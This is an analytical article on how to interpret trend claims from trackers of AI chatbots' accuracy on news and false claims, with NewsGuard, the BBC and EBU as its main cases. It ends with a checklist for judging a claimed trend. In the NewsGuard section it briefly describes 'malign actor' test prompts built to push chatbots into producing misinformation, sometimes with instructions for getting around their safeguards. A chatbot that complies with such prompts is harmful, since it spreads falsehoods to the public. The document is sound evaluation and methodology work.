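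Some false claims are still in an assistant's answers when tracking ends, and leaving them out of the average correction time can reverse a comparison. Suppose assistant A corrects nine of ten false claims, each in about three hours, and assistant B corrects four of the ten, each in about one hour. An average over only the corrected claims makes B look three times as fast. A better measure is the share of all ten claims that each assistant had corrected after 6 hours, 24 hours and 30 days. At six hours, that is 90% for A and 40% for B.

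## Reading the trend lines of existing trackers

Many figures quoted as trends come from studies run only once or twice. The table shows which of the main efforts are continuing series, and it includes two not mentioned earlier. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Information Map* (2026) records which sources assistants show users in a given country. The health policy organisation KFF put the same eleven false health claims to three chatbots in November 2023, March 2024 and August 2024.

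| Operator | Assistants | Rounds | Questions | Grading | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 10 or 11 chatbots | Continuing: monthly from July 2024, quarterly by January 2026 | Ten false claims per round, three prompts each | Analysts | Overall percentages for most rounds |
| AI Watchman | OpenAI and DeepSeek models | Continuing: every two weeks in 2025, weekly by August 2026 | Fixed Wikipedia pages | A program detects refusals | Method and early results |
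| Full Fact | Five models | Trial that began in February 2026 | One per claim, before and after a fact check | Reporters | A list of major errors, without a rate |
| Media and Journalism Research Center | Ten AI systems | Occasional: separate country editions | News, politics and public affairs | Records sources | Hungary edition, August 2026 |
| BBC and EBU | Four | Occasional: December 2024 and May–June 2025 | Audience questions about the news | Journalists | Full reports |
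| KFF | Three chatbots | Occasional: three rounds, 2023–2024 | Eleven fixed health claims | True or false | A short article |
| Innovating for the Public Good | Seven products | One campaign: the 2026 midterms | Google autocomplete suggestions | Accuracy and risk of misleading voters | Headline figures |
| Cen and colleagues | 12 models | Finished: almost daily, July–November 2024 | More than 12,000 variants of 605 questions | Distance between texts | Questions and answers |
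| Stanford HAI | Six | Single: 14 days in February 2026 | 2,100 from BBC reporting | A program reads the chosen option | Paper and project page |
| NPR and NewsGuard | Six chatbots, four search engines | Single: July 2026 | 15 false stories, two prompts each | Journalists | Method and headline results |

### How NewsGuard's audit works

NewsGuard has the longest continuing series about news. In each round, it picks ten false claims spreading online at the time, on subjects such as politics, health, international affairs and companies. It writes three prompts about each claim, so every chatbot gets 30. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* describes an "innocent" prompt that asks about the claim neutrally, a "leading" prompt that assumes the claim is true and asks for more details, and a "malign actor" prompt that is meant to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions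 for getting around its safeguards.

Analysts then sort the answers into three groups. A debunk refutes the claim, a non-response neither repeats nor refutes it, and a false answer repeats it, even if it also advises caution. The false-claim rate is the percentage of all answers that are false, and the fail rate also includes non-responses.

One claim from June 2025 shows how hard the test can be. During the war between Israel and Iran, social media users said flight data proved that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, report that six of 11 chatbots repeated the claim when NewsGuard asked about it six days after it appeared. NewsGuard checked the flight histories and found that none of the planes had entered Iranian airspace, which the tracking site and the airline Cargolux confirmed. But The Telegraph and the Australian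 site News.com.au had already run the story, so a chatbot that accurately summarised these two established outlets would have failed. Under as-of grading, that would be fair only if Cargolux's denial was already online when NewsGuard asked, and Talbot and Olson don't date the denial.

The next table gives the results in percent. The July 2024 figures come from MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*. The others come from NewsGuard's own pages, starting with NewsGuard (2024) and continuing with monthly editions such as NewsGuard's *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024). The last column gives the percentage of answers that were false, excluding non-responses.

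| Round | False-claim rate | Non-responses | Fail rate | False claims among answered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30 | 29 | 59 | 42 |
| August 2024 | 18 | 31 | 49 | 26 |
| September 2024 | 18 | 20 | 38 | 23 |
| October 2024 | 25 | 22 | 46 | 31 |
| November 2024 | 27 | 18 | 44 | 32 |
| December 2024 | 40 | 22 | 62 | 51 |
| March 2025 | 31 | 11 | 42 | 35 |
| April 2025 | 28 | 13 | 42 | 33 |
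| June 2025 | 28 | 12 | 40 | 32 |
| July 2025 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 21 |
| August 2025 | 35 | 0 | 35 | 35 |

Two editions from 2025 do not belong in this series. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) found a fail rate of 24%, but it tested only claims from the Pravda network. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) tested ten chatbots in seven languages and found fail rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese.

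By January 2026, NewsGuard had moved to quarterly rounds. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) puts the false-claim rate at "more than 28%", down from 35% in August 2025, but the January round also included the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Adding an eleventh chatbot that never repeated a false claim would have lowered the August average only to 32%, so DeepSeek cannot account for the whole drop, although the choice of claims could.

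NewsGuard tested the same 11 chatbots again in May 2026, but the public page for that round, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026), gives no percentage. It lists ChatGPT-5.2, as the January page did, although OpenAI had been offering GPT-5.4 to paying users since March. NewsGuard may have tested an older model or left the label unchanged, and anyone comparing the two rounds would need to know which.

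Quarterly rounds also make the series less informative, because four rounds a year test only 40 claims instead of 120.

### Three measures of the same answers

In September 2025, NewsGuard reported that the chatbots' false-claim rate had nearly doubled in a year, from 18% to 35%. Over the same period, their fail rate fell from 49% to 35% because they had stopped declining to answer. The press release, NewsGuard (2025), explains both results correctly in the text, but the subheading incorrectly reads "average fail rate doubles".

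Out of 300 answers in August 2024, 54 repeated a false claim, 93 were non-responses and 153 were debunks. A year later, 105 repeated a false claim, 195 were debunks and none were non-responses. Correct and false answers had therefore both become more common.

For every 100 prompts, the chatbots gave 14 more correct answers and 17 more false ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a false answer does. If a non-response counts as neutral, the change was for the worse whenever a false answer does more than about four fifths as much harm as a correct answer does good. Most people would probably agree that a false answer about an evacuation route or a voting deadline does that much harm, but they might not agree for one about a celebrity.

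Among answered prompts, false claims rose from 26% to 35%. The chatbots may have got no worse at the questions they already answered, because the prompts they declined in 2024 may have been the hardest ones. If the newer chatbots still got 54 of the other 207 prompts wrong, they would need to have failed on 51 of the 93 formerly declined prompts, or 55%, to produce the whole rise. That is a plausible failure rate for difficult prompts. The calculation treats the two rounds as equally difficult, although they used different claims.

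Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that answering more prompts and searching the web also made the chatbots more useful for some questions.

Refusals can distort comparisons between products too. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. Most of the gap arose because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. The share of their answers that contained propaganda was much lower than 53%.

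The choice of starting month matters as much as the choice of measure. August 2024 had one of the two lowest false-claim rates in the series. A comparison starting a month earlier would show a rise from 30% to 35%, and one starting in December 2024 would show a fall from 40% to 35%. One can instead fit a straight line through all eleven rounds in the table.

| Measure | August 2024 to August 2025 | Yearly trend across all eleven rounds | 95% confidence interval |
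|---|---|---|---|
| False-claim rate | +17 points | +5 points | −8 to +18 |
| False claims among answered prompts | +9 points | −3 points | −20 to +14 |
| Fail rate | −14 points | −18 points | −33 to −4 |

Only the fall in the fail rate is clear. Eleven rounds are too few to tell whether the false-claim rate rose or fell. The near doubling accurately describes two months, but the rest of the series gives it little support as a description of the year.

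### Thirty answers and ten claims

A score for one chatbot rests on 30 answers. If they were independent, a score of 35% would have this standard error:

√(0.35 × 0.65 / 30) = 0.087, or 8.7 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval would run from about 18% to 52%. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because a chatbot that finds a bad article about a claim may use it to answer all three prompts. If the 30 answers contain only as much information as 15 independent ones, the interval widens to about 11% to 59%.

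NewsGuard named the chatbots behind its scores for the first time in August 2025. According to The Decoder, Claude did best, with 10% false answers, and Gemini was second, with 16.67%. Claude gave three false answers out of 30 and Gemini gave five, so their ranking depends on two answers. Even if the answers were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 3% to 26% for Claude and 7% to 34% for Gemini.

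Larger differences are more convincing. When tested on the same claims in the first round, the best chatbot repeated false claims in two of its 30 answers and the worst in 21. Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 but repeated false ones almost half the time a year later, too large a change for random sampling alone to explain. This still doesn't show how much Perplexity itself got worse, because it faced different claims in the second year.

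NewsGuard said that a year of audits had made its data on individual companies robust enough to publish. Twelve rounds would indeed give each chatbot about 360 answers on 120 claims. Publishing each chatbot's average over the year would have used those answers much better than comparing two single months.

The overall false-claim rate varies more between rounds than its sample of 300 or more answers would suggest. If those answers were independent, chance would typically move each round's rate about 2.6 points from the average across rounds, but the rates in the table have a standard deviation of about 7 points. This is probably because all the chatbots face the same ten claims, so a round with several hard ones raises every score at once. With a standard deviation of 7 points, two rounds can easily differ by up to 19 points without any lasting trend, which is more than the well-known 17-point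 rise.

This also helps explain why the fail rate fell from 40% in June 2025 to 25% in July. Each claim accounts for a tenth of the score, so replacing two claims that had fail rates of 85% with two that had fail rates of 10% would lower the overall rate by 15 points, even if no chatbot changed.

NewsGuard gives much the same explanation. In June, false claims about the Israel-Iran war, the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers and a fight over the US federal budget spread before reporters could check them. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests that July's rate was lower because there were fewer fast-moving events and more fact checks for the chatbots to find. The fail rate went back up to 35% in August, which fits this view. Most of the 11 competing products are unlikely to have improved sharply in July and got worse again within a month. But nobody can rule out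 that updates contributed, because NewsGuard did not repeat June's claims in July.

NewsGuard was less careful in other months. Its *December 2024 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) calls the rise in the fail rate from 44% to 62% a "strong decline in performance". By March the rate was 42%, and it was the same in April. NewsGuard saw no progress in curbing false information that month, although false answers had fallen by nine and non-responses had risen by nine. A change of nine answers out of 330 is too small to matter, but it shows that the fail rate can stay steady while the false-claim rate changes.

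Repeating about three claims from each round in the next would solve much of this problem, as with the shared questions described earlier. Old claims get easier as fact checks accumulate, so this method is better for comparing chatbots' progress with one another than for measuring overall progress. KFF's eleven claims avoid the problem of changing questions entirely, but they show little about breaking news.

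### Criticisms of the audit

Some observers have objected that the leading and malign prompts are designed to produce falsehoods. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* describes this as "a feature, not a bug", because some users have an agenda and some use chatbots to produce propaganda. A safety test should include both kinds of user. But each kind of prompt makes up exactly a third of the score, and presumably fewer than a third of people who ask about the news are trying to generate misinformation, so the overall rate doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user gets a false answer. Publishing a separate rate for each kind of prompt in every round would meet the objection.

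The July 2026 test with NPR used only neutral and leading prompts, and the chatbots still failed to debunk the claims about a quarter of the time. That is no lower than the fail rate in NewsGuard's July 2025 round, which included malign prompts. The two rounds tested different claims, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that malign prompts produce most of the failures. NPR also reports that Morgan Wack, the Zurich researcher, has tested some of the same chatbots on similar claims and found a similar range of failure rates.

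Another problem is that NewsGuard's audit uses only false claims, so a chatbot that denied everything would get a perfect score. ChatGPT denied a true claim when it told Wired that the United States had not captured Maduro, and the audit cannot detect that kind of mistake. Adding a few true but surprising claims to each round would show whether a chatbot had become better at judging claims or just more likely to reject them.

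NewsGuard also chooses the claims and does not routinely publish all of its prompts and answers. Alyukov and colleagues criticised this in their study of the Pravda network. Others who tried to repeat its audits have sometimes got different results. NewsGuard responds that it tests claims while they are spreading, and that later fact checks, software updates, and users' location, language and subscriptions all affect the answers. This is a good reason to expect different results a month later, but it also means that outsiders can check an old score only from the stored answers. NewsGuard has given researchers some newer claims and prompts on request, which lets them test the method but not the published figures.

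For most of the series, NewsGuard did not say which chatbot got which score. It argued that all chatbots shared the same weaknesses and that naming the worst would distract from this. When it changed the policy in 2025, it gave another reason, saying that anonymity had been meant to encourage AI companies to cooperate but that the stakes had become too high. Without names, nobody could connect a change in the average with an update to a particular product.

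NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the results. It sells testing services to AI companies and licenses them its database of false claims, which is also the source of the audit's questions. It tells potential customers that its testing reduces failures by two thirds or more. Alarming results help to sell these services, and a company that licensed the database might do better in the audit without becoming better at handling other false claims. This does not show that any score is wrong, and NewsGuard publishes its grading rules. Readers could judge how much the interest matters if a sample of answers were independently regraded and the tested companies that are customers were listed.

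### The BBC and EBU rounds

The BBC generated answers for its first study in December 2024 and published the results in February 2025. Journalists found significant issues in 51% of the answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. For the second round, the BBC and the EBU worked with broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. The broadcasters collected answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports significant issues in 45% of 2,709 answers to a shared set of 30 questions.

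The six-point drop between the two rates means very little, because the first comes from the BBC alone and the second from 22 organisations. Only the BBC had two rounds of data, and in its answers the rate fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237.

If the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for this 14-point fall would be about 6 to 22 points. But all four assistants answered the same questions, so their results may be correlated. If the four always passed or failed together, the margin of error would double from about 8 points to 16, and the interval would include zero. The assistants differ enough that the true margin is probably closer to 8 points.

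Accuracy improved less clearly. The share of answers with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance. Gemini's share fell from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve. Sourcing improved for every assistant except Gemini, and the share of answers that confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%.

Several changes in method also affected the comparison:

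- The BBC used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions of all four assistants in the second. This probably made the second round's scores worse.
- The broadcasters had to agree on the second set of questions further in advance, so fewer concerned stories that were still developing. This probably made the scores better.
- The two rounds differed slightly in their methods and in how they defined some of the results.

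The second change could have a large effect. Across all the broadcasters, and excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake had significant issues, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Replacing five of 30 questions like the earthquake one with five like the World Cup one would lower the overall rate by about six points. The BBC and EBU fairly describe the comparison as giving a sense of the overall direction.

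The broadcasters' test also differs from ordinary use because each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their sites removed the blocks during the test. The results therefore reflect how assistants treat public broadcasters' journalism more than how they answer news questions in general. The broadcasters also have an interest in the results, since they want regulators to hold AI companies to account and publishers to have more control over their content. They reduced the risk of bias by hiding the assistants' names from the 271 journalists who graded the answers and by checking every significant issue those journalists reported.

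Results varied widely by country and language. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of answers across all the broadcasters but in 47% of the BBC's. A tracker that added countries between rounds could therefore show a steep decline in Gemini's sourcing even if Gemini had not changed. Each broadcaster graded its own answers, so part of the gap may reflect differences in how strictly they graded.

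The BBC comparison and NewsGuard's tracker both show improvement over roughly the same six months, with different questions and graders. Between December 2024 and June 2025, NewsGuard's false-claim rate fell from 40% to 28% and its fail rate from 62% to 40%. NewsGuard's headline figure, a near doubling of false claims, covers a different period, which explains much of its apparent conflict with the BBC result. Refusals also fell in both trackers, and in the BBC comparison they went from 3% of answers in the first round to 0.5% in the international one. The agreement on accuracy is encouraging but weak, because December was NewsGuard's worst round and a fall afterwards was likely anyway.

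When the second report came out, EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) said that the organisers were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The October 2025 study was still in use nine months later, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cited it in coverage of an EBU event in Geneva. The two rounds are only partly comparable and do not yet form a trend line.

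### A checklist for a claimed trend

The following questions catch most of the mistakes that turn separate results into a trend.

1. When did the testers collect the answers? In April 2026, Çıtak (2026) presented the BBC and EBU findings as new research, although the answers were ten months old and some of the assistants had since changed models.
2. Do the old and new figures come from the same study? The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT's search feature got 57% of 200 queries completely wrong, and then states that the numbers "have not improved". Its evidence is a different study of a different group of assistants, plus NewsGuard's figures from 2025. Unreliable answers in both studies do not show that the rate stayed the same.
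3. Do both figures measure the same thing? A false-claim rate, a fail rate and a rate of "significant issues" are not interchangeable. Lin and Blachez's 24% for Western chatbots is a fail rate on pro-China claims, so it is no sign of progress from NewsGuard's 35%.
4. What happened to refusals and missing answers? Ask for the number of correct, false and declined answers, and recalculate the percentages if necessary.
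5. Were the questions the same or equally hard? If they were new, look for shared questions or some other adjustment for difficulty.
6. Did the assistants, subscription plans, countries or languages change? A new product in the average can move the line by several points.
7. How many separate questions or claims are there, and not just how many answers?
8. Does the trend survive a different starting point? Try the rounds before and after the first one, and use the whole series where possible.
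9. Who graded the answers, and did the grader or the rules change? Find out in particular how the graders treated an answer that repeated a claim with a warning.
10. Who benefits from the result, and can anyone else check it against stored answers?
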